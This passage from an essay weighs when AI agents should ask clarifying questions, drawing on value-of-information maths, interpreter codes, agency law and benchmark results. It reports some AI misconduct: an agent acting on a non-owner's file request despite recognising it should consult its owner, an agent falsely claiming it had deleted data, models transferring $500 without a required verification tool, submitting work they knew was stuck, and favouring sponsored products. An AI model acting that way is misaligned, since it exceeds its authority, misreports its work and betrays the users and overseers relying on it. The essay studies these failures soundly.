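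The short rule can overstate the value of a question when the agent has a safe alternative. Suppose that leaving both meetings in place is worth 0 and the agent is only 70% sure. Cancelling now has an expected value of −2, so without an answer the agent should leave both meetings in place. A clear answer would raise the expected value from 0 to 10, so the question is worth 10, but the short rule gives 0.3 × 40 = 12.

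When a request has more than two possible readings, the agent multiplies the probability of each reading by what it would lose if that reading were correct, then adds up the results. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) call this sum expected regret and test whether it explains when people ask clarifying questions. In their first experiment, 125 people chose replies to questions such as a customer's "What drinks do you have?" They were more likely to ask what the customer wanted when they didn't know the customer's tastes and the list of drinks was long. When the list was short, they tended to name every drink.

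The second experiment fits the rule less well. In it, 120 people rated how they would respond to instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" Having two cabinets instead of one raised the rating for asking by about 20 points on a 100-point scale, but a third cabinet added nothing. When the possible mistake was more serious, such as breaking down the wrong door instead of opening the wrong cabinet, the rating rose by only about 4.5 points. People took the stakes into account, but they seem mostly to have asked whenever they were unsure.

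### When the answer may not settle the matter

So far the user has always given a clear and correct answer. Suppose instead that a quarter of replies give the agent no new information, such as "the one I told you about". In the irreversible case, the agent gets 10 after a useful reply and its original 2 after a useless one. The expected value after asking is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8, so the question is worth 8 − 2 = 6, down from 8 when every reply was useful. For replies like these, the agent can multiply the short rule's result by the chance of a useful answer.

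Wrong answers do more damage than useless ones. If a hurried user names the wrong meeting 5% of the time, following the answer is worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−30) = 8, so the question is again worth 6. If the user is wrong 20% of the time, the answer is no more reliable than the agent's own guess, so an agent that has to cancel one of the two meetings gains nothing by asking.

By the same reasoning, asking "Proceed with cancellation?" does not help the agent find out which meeting the user meant, because a yes leaves the agent's beliefs unchanged.

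Reducing uncertainty isn't always useful. If an agent would cancel the user's meeting whether the user is ill or on holiday, it gains nothing by asking which is true. Some methods still reward questions for how much they reduce uncertainty (their information gain). For example, in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) train a model to ask questions whose answers raise the probability it assigns to the user's true goal. That works well if every part of the goal affects the task about equally, but it doesn't distinguish a detail that could ruin the result from one that hardly matters. The distinction may matter in practice. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) adapted the value-of-information method into a filter based on information gain, and this filter didn't reduce the demand on users' attention.

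### How well the method works

Dong and colleagues tested their method with two models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on four kinds of task:

- guessing which of 100 animals someone has in mind, with a reward of 1 for a correct guess
- diagnosing which of 15 conditions a patient has, with a reward of 10
- predicting which of three flights a traveller would prefer, based on five earlier choices
- buying a product online from a request with details removed, such as "buy a t-shirt"

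The researchers compared their method with agents that never asked, asked a fixed number of questions, followed a prompt to ask when needed, or asked until their confidence reached a cut-off. They tried several fixed numbers and cut-offs. Their method, which was not tuned, matched or beat the best of these alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

One pair of games shows how the stakes changed the behaviour of the value-of-information agent. Each question cost 0.05. In the animal game, this agent stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed an alpaca, while an agent with a 90% confidence cut-off went on to question 17 and gave the same answer. In the medical game, the agent with the cut-off stopped after nine questions, 90% confident in the wrong diagnosis, while the value-of-information agent continued to question 13 and made the correct diagnosis.

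The results described as "matched" include some small shortfalls. On the two guessing games combined, with GPT-4.1 and a cost of 0.01 per question, the method scored 14.14, compared with 14.40 for a fixed policy that asked up to 20 questions. In online shopping at a cost of 0.05, it scored 0.52, compared with 0.54 for an agent that never asked.

The method did worse when questions had a high cost. With Gemini on the guessing games, it beat the best alternative by 1.36 points at a cost of 0.05 but fell 0.90 behind at 0.10. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while never asking scored 0. An agent that estimated values correctly would do at least as well on average as one that never asked, because it could always choose not to ask. The negative score therefore suggests that the method overestimated the benefit of its questions.

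The conditions were also fairly easy for the method because the researchers told the agent the penalties for making a mistake and for asking a question, which real users rarely do. But both models date from 2025 and are much weaker than current ones, which might estimate the probabilities better.

A newer version, *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), accounts for users who correct an agent after it has acted. It compares the value of asking with the value of acting. The value of asking is the expected result after an answer, minus the cost of the question and the answer. The value of acting is the expected result now, plus what the agent could gain by trying again after a correction, minus the cost of the correction. When the cost of correction is low, the agent often calculates that asking first has no advantage,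 which is the main claim of those who want agents to act on stated assumptions.

On a test of household tasks, this method satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions on that test, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also scored around 6 percentage points higher than an agent that always asked. A language model played the users, though, so the result doesn't show how willing real people are to correct an agent.

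### The model estimates its own doubt

The calculation depends on the model's own probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose the agent assigns a 99% probability to its guess about the Thursday meeting when it should assign 80%. It values the question at 0.01 × 40 = 0.4 and acts without asking, although the correct value is 0.2 × 40 = 8. Dong and colleagues found that their models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less accurate for medical conditions.

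Supporters can reply that the probabilities often don't need to be very accurate. With a loss of 40 and a cost of 1, an agent that estimates 95% when the right figure is 80% still asks, because both are below 97.5%. The method also did well on the medical task despite the poorer estimates. An agent can also trust its guesses less after users correct it, as Paek and Horvitz proposed. Developers could check the probabilities against practice cases with known answers, as the KnowNo method for robots does.

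This calculation doesn't help with a reading the agent never considered, because the agent in effect gives that reading zero probability and therefore zero expected loss. The court interpreter who said "thunder" for a gunshot would have calculated that a question was worthless. One remedy is to reserve a small probability, say 2%, for a meaning the agent hasn't thought of. If a mistake would cause a loss of 400, a question that could reveal it would be worth up to 8. The agent would then check before nearly every action that risks a very large loss, much as the other two positions recommend for irreversible actions.

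### Someone has to set the costs

A developer has to decide how bad a wrong cancellation is and how much a user minds being interrupted, because the formulas don't provide these values. If the developer sets the cost of a question too low, the agent will ask too often, and if they set it too high, the agent will guess when it should ask. Dong and colleagues also assign the same cost to every question, although the tenth question probably annoys a user more than the first. They accept that this is a simplification and say a better measure of cost could replace it.

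The best reply is that every other rule also implies values for these costs without stating them. An agent that asks whenever it is less than 90% sure behaves as if a mistake were always ten times as bad as a question. Horvitz makes the same point about cut-offs that designers or users choose directly. If the costs are stated, people can at least argue about them.

The cost estimates can also be rough, because only their ratio matters. An agent that is 80% sure which meeting to cancel only has to judge whether cancelling the wrong one would be more than five times as bad as asking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let users set the costs of reading questions, writing answers and receiving the wrong result. Most people would probably never change the defaults, so the developer's choices would still matter a lot.

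A user may also want to make a decision themselves, even if the agent would have guessed correctly. The formulas can account for this by giving a lower value to a correct guess made without asking, but only if someone thinks to include this preference.

### Looking only one question ahead

Dong and colleagues and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues both calculate a question's value as if the agent would act right after the answer. This can make a useful series of questions look worthless. Suppose a user wants to book a non-refundable trip, and the agent doesn't know which of two cities or which of two dates they want. All four combinations are equally likely. The right booking is worth 10, a wrong one −30 and no booking 0.

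If the agent asks only about the city, it still has an even chance of getting the date wrong, so booking is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−30) = −10. The agent would do better not to book, so the question appears to be worth 0. The same is true if it asks only about the date. But asking both questions would guarantee a result worth 10. If each question costs 1, the agent gives up a net gain of 8 because neither question is worth asking on its own.

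Calculating the value of every possible series of questions quickly becomes impractical. With five candidate questions and two possible answers to each, looking one question ahead means considering 10 cases, and looking three ahead means considering 1,000. Paek and Horvitz cite earlier work on diagnosis in which looking one step ahead was a reasonable approximation. An agent that looks only one question ahead can still ask many questions if each is worth asking, because it recalculates after each answer.

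For the trip, the agent can easily fix this by treating "Which city, and which date?" as one question, which is worth 10. This is harder when the second question depends on the answer to the first, as when the choice of city determines which hotels to ask about. Looking one step ahead also ignores the option of asking later, though an answer is usually worth less once the agent has done work that depends on it.

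## How far interpreters' rules apply to an agent that acts

A court interpreter only has to pass words on, but an AI agent has to act on them, so the interpreter's rule against guessing may not suit agents. If it did, developers could adopt this much simpler rule and skip most of the work of estimating what each question is worth.

In one of the Judicial Council of California's examples, a witness says, "Tell them I was home last night." The interpreter translates the sentence as it stands, without turning it into a direct answer to the lawyer. But an agent given the same sentence by its user has to decide who "them" refers to, how to reach them and what to write.

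### Where the two jobs differ

An agent that has to cancel a meeting can't preserve an ambiguity in the request as an interpreter would. But when an agent relays a message, the interpreter's rule fits well. If a user says "let the supplier know we may be late with the payment" and the agent writes that the payment will be late, it has changed the message. The same can happen when a main agent gives part of a job to a helper agent. If the main agent changes "clean up the old reports" to "delete the old reports", the helper can't tell that the original request was ambiguous.

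An agent's user may also be absent. In court, someone who can settle an interpreter's doubt is usually in the room and can answer in seconds, while an agent's user may be asleep. People in a courtroom can also catch mistakes, because a lawyer can object or a second interpreter can pass a note. If an agent guesses wrong overnight, there may be nobody to stop it until morning. The user's absence therefore makes asking slower and guessing riskier, and doesn't by itself favour either.

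The third difference is neutrality. Interpreters mustn't help one side, but an agent should use everything it legitimately knows about what its user wants. An agent filling in an airline form that accepts only pounds also has to convert "20 kilos" into pounds, which California's interpreters mustn't do.

One of the main reasons for the court rule doesn't apply to agents, because they don't have to be impartial between their user and everyone else. The danger that a question will change the answer also matters less, because a user who hears the options is free to want something new, whereas a witness is describing the past. The remaining reason is that other people treat the interpreter's words as the speaker's own. That applies fully to an agent that writes to people on its user's behalf, but it doesn't justify a general ban on guessing.

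### Four rules that carry over

An agent may infer that its user means the supplier call, but it shouldn't present details it made up as the user's own. If the online form for cancelling the call has a box for the reason and the agent types "illness", the supplier will believe the user said so, just as a jury would believe the witness said "tweezers". The agent can leave the box blank, or ask the user for the reason if the form requires one.

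Questions should go to whoever has the authority to answer them. A court interpreter asks through the judge, and an agent should usually ask the user. The supplier can say when the call is, but not whether the user still wants it. Agents don't reliably follow this rule. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, describes an agent that recognised it should consult its owner before acting on someone else's request about files, then carried out the request anyway. In another case, an impostor got administrator access by copying a display name. Developers may therefore have to build the rule into the software, for example by making it accept approval for deletions only from the owner's verified account.

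An agent should also make clear when it is speaking for itself. If it emails a supplier from the user's account and writes "I'm not sure which contract you mean", the supplier will think the user has lost track of the contracts. "This is Maria's AI assistant, checking which contract you mean" avoids the confusion. The user should also be able to see the exchange, for the same reason that medical interpreters have to report private conversations.

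The last rule is to correct errors openly. NCIHC's draft has interpreters consider whether something they learned later shows that an earlier word choice was wrong, and suggests they begin the correction with "The interpreter made a mistake." An agent that later discovers it cancelled the wrong meeting should be equally direct. It also has more to repair than an interpreter does, because it has to restore the meeting and tell the supplier.

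An agent's account of its own actions can be wrong. Cheong and colleagues describe an agent that assured a researcher it had deleted certain names from its memory. It had removed them from a stored file, but they were still in the current session. Corrections will be more trustworthy if they draw on a log that the software keeps automatically.

### Human agents with ambiguous instructions

These four rules cover how to ask and how to own up, but not how much doubt justifies a question. The law on human agents is more useful for that. In law, an agent is someone, such as a broker or lawyer, who acts for another person, the principal, and under that person's control. Like AI agents, human agents have to act on instructions that leave things out.

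The leading English case is the House of Lords' *Ireland v. Livingston* (1872). Under its rule, if an instruction is ambiguous and the agent acts in good faith on one reasonable reading, the principal can't disown the result by saying they meant the other. A New York court applied the same reasoning in *Kinnear v. Powell* (1893), a dispute about the terms for carrying a ship's cargo. The court said the defendants would not have been liable if the disputed phrase had come from the plaintiff's own letters of instruction, because an agent may in good faith adopt "a permissible construction".

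But when an instruction is obviously ambiguous and there is time to check, the agent may have to check. Lawyers usually cite the Court of Appeal's *European Asian Bank A.G. v. Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983) for this qualification. That case concerned a letter of credit, which is a bank's undertaking to pay a seller.

For the Thursday meeting, the two cases point to different answers in different circumstances:

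- The agent could see only one meeting, because the other was on a calendar it had no access to. Cancelling the one it saw was a reasonable reading.
- The agent could see both meetings, and the user was online. The agent should have asked.
- The agent could see both, the user was on a flight and the supplier needed an answer within ten minutes. If cancelling the wrong meeting would do little harm, the agent could choose the likelier one.

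The two conditions in the 1983 qualification correspond to parts of the short rule for valuing a question. An obvious ambiguity suggests a substantial chance of error, and time to check suggests that asking will do little harm. The qualification leaves out the size of the possible loss, though a court deciding whether an agent acted reasonably would presumably consider it.

American law uses a similar test. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of case law that judges widely treat as authoritative, says an agent has authority to act if they reasonably believe, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants them to (quoted in Open Casebook's *Actual Authority*). *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains this as what a reasonable person would do in the same situation with the same knowledge. Authority also covers steps the principal didn't mention but the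 job requires. In an example from Open Casebook, Paul asks Adam to auction his figurines, and Adam can accept bids without checking with Paul first.

Kolt (2026), who applies this law to AI agents, notes that a human agent must sometimes seek clarification, but that doing so burdens the principal and can undermine the point of delegating. Principals can also be vague on purpose, because they expect the agent to be better placed to decide when the time comes. A user who says "pick a decent hotel near the conference" wants the agent to choose one, and may be annoyed to be asked which.

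### Good faith and silence

*Ireland v. Livingston* protects only agents who act in good faith. As Kolt explains, an agent may not use a gap in its instructions to benefit itself or a third party without the principal's consent. An agent told to "book a reasonable flight" could do this by favouring an airline that pays its developer. Cheong and colleagues cite a test of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. A guess can therefore be a plausible reading of the request and still be disloyal. An agent needn't be neutral between its user and a supplier, but it does need some of the interpreter's independence from outside interests.

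Silence can also count as approval. In the High Court of Australia's *International Paper Co. v. Spicer* (1906), a New York paper manufacturer had agents in Sydney whose written terms required contracts to "be submitted for approval". That could mean no contract was binding until the company approved it, or that a contract stood unless the company objected. The judges held that if the people dealing with the agents had relied on the second reading, and the company hadn't objected within a reasonable time, a jury could infer that it had agreed.

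An AI agent that states an assumption and carries on is also treating silence as agreement. By the court's reasoning, that is fair if the user has had a reasonable time to object, but not if the agent sent the payment a minute after stating the assumption, or stated it only in a progress note the user never saw.

### Objections to the legal comparison

Cheong and colleagues argue that agency law transfers badly to AI. A human agent normally answers to an identifiable principal, but the company that trained the model, the developer who built the product and the user all shape what an AI agent does. Licensing exams, professional codes and past lawsuits have established what a reasonable human broker would do, so courts can judge brokers by that standard, but AI agents have no equivalent. Unlike a human agent, an AI agent also has no money or reputation to lose if it guesses carelessly.

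Desai and Riedl (2026) are more optimistic, arguing that ordinary features of software engineering meet several of agency law's concerns in ways "arguably stronger than" the law's discipline of a human agent. For instance, a shop's server can reject any purchase above a set limit, however the agent interprets its instructions. This addresses the problem of deterrence well, because the limit works even if the agent can't be punished. But it doesn't help the agent decide which of two meetings to cancel when it is allowed to cancel either.

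Cheong and colleagues also point out that a legal duty works differently for software. The law expects a human agent to recognise when to consult the principal, and a court can judge afterwards whether they should have. With an AI agent, someone has to anticipate when it will need to consult and design it to do so. "Act reasonably" is therefore a sensible aim for a developer but not yet an instruction that a program can follow. Calculating what a question is worth is one way to make it specific enough.

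The biggest weakness of the comparison is that these cases mostly decide who bears a loss after something has gone wrong. An agent whose reading was permissible may escape liability even though a ten-second question would have produced a better result. With AI, this would probably protect the company that supplies the agent, which could argue that users should bear losses caused by their own vague wording. That would be harsh on people who write short instructions because the product encourages them to. Developers can adopt the standard of conduct (choose a reasonable reading in good faith, and check obvious ambiguities when there is time) without accepting that the user should bear the loss.

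### AI systems that interpret

An AI system that interprets between a doctor and a patient does the job the interpreters' codes were written for, so the differences above mostly disappear. To meet the codes, it would have to notice a doubt, pause the conversation, question the right person, make clear that the question was its own and correct any earlier mistake aloud. A translation program that turns each remark into one fluent sentence does none of this. If it has to choose between a singular and a plural "you", it picks one without asking, and a doctor who doesn't know the language can't tell that the other was possible.

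Software could do some of this more easily than a person. It could ask its own questions in a different voice from the one it uses for the patient, so that listeners would know whether "I" meant the patient or the software. On a screen, it could show two possible translations side by side, labelled as alternatives so that the speaker wouldn't seem to be hesitating between them.

A translation program could also check its work by translating its version back for the speaker to confirm. NCIHC's draft suggests something similar for people who speak in their second language and may not have said what they meant. But this check can fail when a word has two meanings. If a program had translated "intoxicado" as "intoxicated" and then turned that back into "intoxicado", Willie Ramirez's mother would have agreed that it was right. The program would have needed to know both meanings to ask her a question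 that separated them, such as "Did he eat something that made him ill, or did he take drugs?"

Under another rule in the draft, interpreters who don't know a patient's regional variety of a language should ask whether someone better qualified is available. If nobody is, they should warn everyone that they may have to ask for clarification more often. This rule would suit software particularly well because developers can measure which languages their program handles badly. The program could then give the same warning at the start of an appointment and offer to call a human interpreter.

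### How to test the comparison

Researchers could give the same agent the same set of unclear tasks under three different instructions. The first, adapted from the interpreters' rule, would tell the agent never to guess and to ask whenever it has any doubt. The second, adapted from the agency cases, would tell it to act on a reasonable reading but check an obvious ambiguity if there is time. The third would simply tell it to ask when necessary. The principals would have to be real users, because the experiment needs to measure how long people take to answer and whether they notice wrong guesses.

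The comparison with interpreters would be more useful than the differences between the jobs suggest if the interpreters' rule prevented many more serious mistakes and added only a few questions. It would be misleading if most of the extra questions were about things the agent could have looked up or that users had meant to leave to it. The four rules that carry over need a separate test, because an agent could follow them however often it asked questions. One such test would compare how many wrong guesses users discovered in time to reverse them, with and without the rules.

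A fair test of AI interpreters would pair ambiguous sentences with nearly identical clear ones, as Liu and colleagues did with agents' tasks. Bilingual judges would check whether the AI's clarifying questions improved the translations. The test should also include human interpreters, because the error counts by Flores and colleagues don't show how much the interpreters' own rule improves accuracy.

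## Whether models can tell when they need to ask

All three positions on when agents should ask assume that an agent can notice an unclear instruction. But noticing isn't enough. To ask at the right times, an agent needs three abilities:

- Noticing that the request is unclear. The agent sees that "cancel my Thursday meeting" fits two meetings.
- Judging whether the gap matters to the result. Cancelling the wrong meeting could annoy a supplier, or both entries could be old reminders that nobody needs.
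- Acting on that judgement. The agent asks, instead of mentioning the doubt in its reasoning and cancelling one of the meetings anyway.

An agent that silently cancels the wrong meeting may have failed at any of the three.

### Models that recognise ambiguity but rarely ask

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) measured awareness and behaviour separately on the same questions. They took 1,000 factual questions from AmbigQA, a public collection whose annotators had labelled 575 of them ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions had different actresses.

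Ten models did two tasks. In the first, they answered each question, and another model checked whether the response asked for clarification. In the second, they only had to say whether the question was ambiguous. These are the results for five of them:

| Model | Called an ambiguous question ambiguous | Called a clear question ambiguous | Asked about an ambiguous question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
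| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |

GPT-4.1 recognised three quarters of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous but asked for clarification on only one in 300. None of the ten models tested asked for clarification on more than 5%. Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards direct answers.

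The second column of figures makes the "knowing" less impressive, because GPT-4o also called most of the clear questions ambiguous. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the ten models, averaged 62% accuracy across the two kinds of question, compared with 50% for random guessing. The prompts may also have widened the gap between recognising ambiguity and acting on it. The judging prompt defined ambiguity very broadly, to include any question that could refer to different times or contexts, while the other task asked for an answer. A fairer summary is that these models had a weak sense of ambiguity and almost never acted on it.

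Compared with people, the models also attributed ambiguity too often to a name shared by several people or things, and too rarely to unclear scope. The question "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" has unclear scope because the answer could be a continent, a front or a single battle. Many instructions to agents, such as "clean up the old reports", are unclear in the same way.

Su and Cardie then repeated both tasks with Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question. The passages raised average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46% to 55%, but eight of the ten models asked for clarification even less often, and the other two asked no more often than before. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of asking fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. Su and Cardie attribute this to models taking the passages as a sign that the question is answerable. That fits GPT-4o, which recognised 62.4% of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous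 with the passages, down from 80.3% without them. It doesn't fully fit Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which recognised more of them with the passages (64.0%) but still asked less often. Perhaps a model with an answer available is less likely to ask, even when it recognises the ambiguity. This would be a problem for agents, which normally read files before they act.

Newer models have replaced all ten, so these figures say little about how often current models ask.

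### Agents that have to decide whether to hold back

Liu and colleagues' AgentAbstain tests more recent models on tasks with tools. It has 263 pairs of tasks, each with a sound version and a flawed one, and an agent that chose at random would get both right in at most 25% of pairs. Liu and colleagues tested 17 models on eight kinds of flaw, two of which concern unclear requests:

| Model | Missing detail | Ambiguous action | Average of all eight |
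|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 33.3% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.3% | 50.0% | 59.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.9% | 36.7% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 33.3% | 52.5% |
| GLM-5 | 49.1% | 53.3% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4o | 43.8% | 19.2% | 33.0% |

Sixteen of the 17 models did better on missing details than on ambiguous actions, with averages of about 51% and 39%. This is evidence against the idea that ambiguity is easier to notice than missing information. It isn't conclusive, because each kind of flaw had fewer than 40 pairs and the ambiguous tasks may just have been harder.

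The two leading models had almost the same total score but different strengths. Gemini 3.1 Pro carried out 90.5% of the sound tasks and held back on 65.4% of the flawed ones. Claude Opus 4.7 carried out 76.5% of the sound tasks and held back on 79.0% of the flawed ones, and was the only model better at holding back than at acting.

The study also provides some evidence on the second ability, judging whether a gap matters. An agent that weighed the consequences should decline or ask more often before sending an email or deleting a file than before writing a report. But the agents did so at nearly the same rate, in 63.0% of the flawed tasks that would have changed something and 62.0% of those that only called for information. This is a rough test, because a wrong report can do more harm than a wrong email, but it provides no evidence that the agents took the stakes into account.

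An agent may have a doubt and still not act on it. Some tasks had flaws that appeared only during the work, such as two records that disagreed. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, a tool had already returned the evidence before the agent went ahead. The agent may have overlooked that evidence. But in other runs, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a tool for verifying a payment was missing, then transferred $500 anyway.

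AgentAbstain gives a refusal the same credit as a question, so a high score doesn't show that an agent would have asked for the right information.

### Agents that have to find several gaps

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) checked what agents asked in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. Annotators created three to five information gaps in each of 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. One task asks for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent can ask a simulated user questions, and the user supplies the missing information if a question targets a gap and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". The gaps are too hard to guess, and the researchers kept only tasks that models almost always failed when they couldn't ask.

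The main score, Ask-F1, combines precision and recall as Matsnev's F1 does, but counts individual questions and gaps instead of whole tasks. Precision is the share of questions that target a gap, and recall is the share of gaps the agent resolves by asking. Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent asks 50 questions, of which only four target a gap, each resolving a different one. Its recall is 80%, its precision is 8%, and its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

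| Task and model | Pass rate with full information | Pass rate when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database: Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Database: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Database: GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Database: GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
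| Software: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Software: GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Software: GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| Software: Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

The models could do most of the tasks when they had all the information, so the low pass rates come mainly from the missing information. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Ask-F1 on databases and the worst on software, which suggests that the ability to tell when to ask doesn't carry over easily between kinds of work. Trinh and colleagues think software is harder because models know so much about common practice that they fill in missing details with plausible defaults.

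The researchers also used a model to classify more than 3,600 failed runs. The GPT models mostly worked from false assumptions without identifying that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 more often failed at the last step. In 45% of the failures related to following the user's aims, its reasoning stated that it was stuck, but it submitted its work anyway.

### The newest models

All of these models are now out of date, and the newest ones do far better. The current leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* includes these scores, which appear to be pass rates over both kinds of task:

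| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.67 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.33 |
| Grok 4.7 | 76.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.32 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.67 |

An agent passes a task if at least one of its three attempts is correct, and an attempt can hardly be correct unless the agent resolves every gap. So Claude Fable 5.2 must have found and asked about all the gaps in at least one attempt on roughly three quarters of the tasks. Part of the improvement since the original paper probably comes from changes to the test, since Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about 24% in the paper and scores 38% on this leaderboard. But Fable 5.2 scores twice as high as Opus 4.6 on the same leaderboard.

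This is strong evidence that the best current models can notice gaps and ask about them when the set-up encourages it. Scale Labs tells every agent that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask when it can't resolve something itself, so the results don't measure how often agents ask unprompted during long tasks.

The leaderboard is weaker evidence that these models know when not to ask. The pass rate doesn't count needless questions, and every task contains gaps, so an agent that questioned everything could do well. Developers could also have trained on the 200 public tasks. AgentAbstain's sound tasks would show whether an agent held back too often, but Liu and colleagues' results stop at GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

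### How to measure a model's doubt

To calculate the value of asking a question, an agent needs a numerical estimate of its own uncertainty. The simplest way to get one is to ask the model how confident it is, but models tend to overstate their confidence. Matsnev found that GPT-5.1's stated confidence in its actions exceeded its actual success rate on all five sets of tasks, by averages of 24 to 66 percentage points.

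Another method is to run the same request several times and see how much the answers differ. Researchers often summarise the spread as entropy:

H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Here p is the share of runs that gave a particular answer. H is 0 if every run gives the same answer and 1 if the runs split evenly between two answers.

Sampled answers can agree even when the request is ambiguous. Suppose an agent thinks there is an 80% chance that "my Thursday meeting" means the supplier call and a 20% chance that it means the budget review. If the developer runs it ten times and it always chooses the likelier reading, all ten runs cancel the supplier call and H is 0, as if the request were clear. The entropy of the two readings is 0.72. Agreement between the runs shows that the agent chooses the same reading consistently, but it is only weak evidence that the user meant that reading.

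Answers can also agree because different readings of a question have the same answer. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the tallest building in the world, which may be the same whether one measures to the tip or to the highest occupied floor. The agent often doesn't need to ask in such cases, but the ambiguity can matter later. If a user has two meetings on Thursday, both in Room 4, an agent can safely answer "Where's my Thursday meeting?" If the user then says "Cancel it", the agent needs to know which one.

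The opposite error happens when a clear question has several good answers. A model asked to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War might say the Royalists half the time and the Parliamentarians the other half. H is then 1, even though the question needs no clarification. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) used this example in *Why Don't You Know?*, which tested 16 measures of doubt on five models, including GPT-4.1. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one with a key detail removed. A measure scored 1 if it ranked the model's responses perfectly from most to least reliable, and 0 if it did no better than chance.

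| Questions | Stated confidence | Entropy of sampled answers, grouped by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Single answer, mixed with ambiguous questions | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Several acceptable answers | 0.26 | 0.43 |

All 16 measures did worse when something besides the model's lack of knowledge also caused doubt. If a developer used one of them to decide when the model should ask, the model would therefore fail to ask some necessary questions and ask some unnecessary ones.

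Nahum and colleagues have a model list ways to clarify a request instead of answering it, then group the clarifications that mean the same thing and calculate the entropy of the groups. An ambiguous question scored higher than a clear one 63.3% of the time, compared with 60.9% for the best method based on answers and 50% by chance. Their method generated between a quarter and a twenty-sixth as much text, but it still detects ambiguity poorly. It also misses any interpretation that the model doesn't list.

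### Unsure of the intent or unsure of the answer

A clarifying question can resolve doubt about what the user meant, but it doesn't help if the model can't answer the clarified question. Zhang and Choi gave GPT-3 a set of factual questions, and it got 51.8% right without clarification and 61.8% with it. It still got 38% wrong after clarification, so if it had asked whenever it was likely to be wrong, many of its clarifying questions would have been useless.

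Zhang and Choi's method, Intent-Sim, tries to isolate uncertainty about what the user means. The model writes a clarifying question, then plays the user and answers it ten times. A program groups the answers by meaning and calculates their entropy. For "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", 80% of the simulated users meant awards she had won and 20% meant nominations. The model can detect this split without knowing either number.

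The method scored best in four of six combinations of model and task, but those scores ranged only from about 0.50 (chance) to 0.63. With GPT-3 on factual questions, asking about the 30% of questions with the highest entropy brought 49% of the benefit of asking about all of them. Choosing questions by ordinary disagreement among answers did just as well. The tests used GPT-3 and Llama 2, which are several generations old, so current models might simulate users better.

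Matsnev applied a similar distinction to agents. At each step, the agent states its confidence in its next action and, separately, how uncertain the request is, from 0 for a request that specifies everything to 1 for one that lacks critical details. It has to ask if the request's uncertainty is 0.5 or more. A single score would mix up these two kinds of uncertainty. An agent choosing among hundreds of similar black leather jackets may have little confidence in its next click even though the request is clear. If the request is "find me a shirt", the agent may be confident in its next click without knowing the size.

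These are the F1 scores with a single confidence number and with the two separate numbers:

| Model | Shopping, one number | Shopping, two numbers | Household tasks, one number | Household tasks, two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
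| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.72 |

Separating the numbers helped in nine cases out of ten, but only three of the ten resulting scores clearly beat the 0.67 that an agent would get by always asking. When GPT-5.1 asked a question while shopping, the task was underspecified only 27% of the time, compared with about 50% for an agent that asked at random. Average task success also fell from 28.6% to 27.0%, apparently because of the extra reporting. In failed runs, Matsnev saw agents spend much of their reasoning on whether the request was clear.

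### What would settle the point

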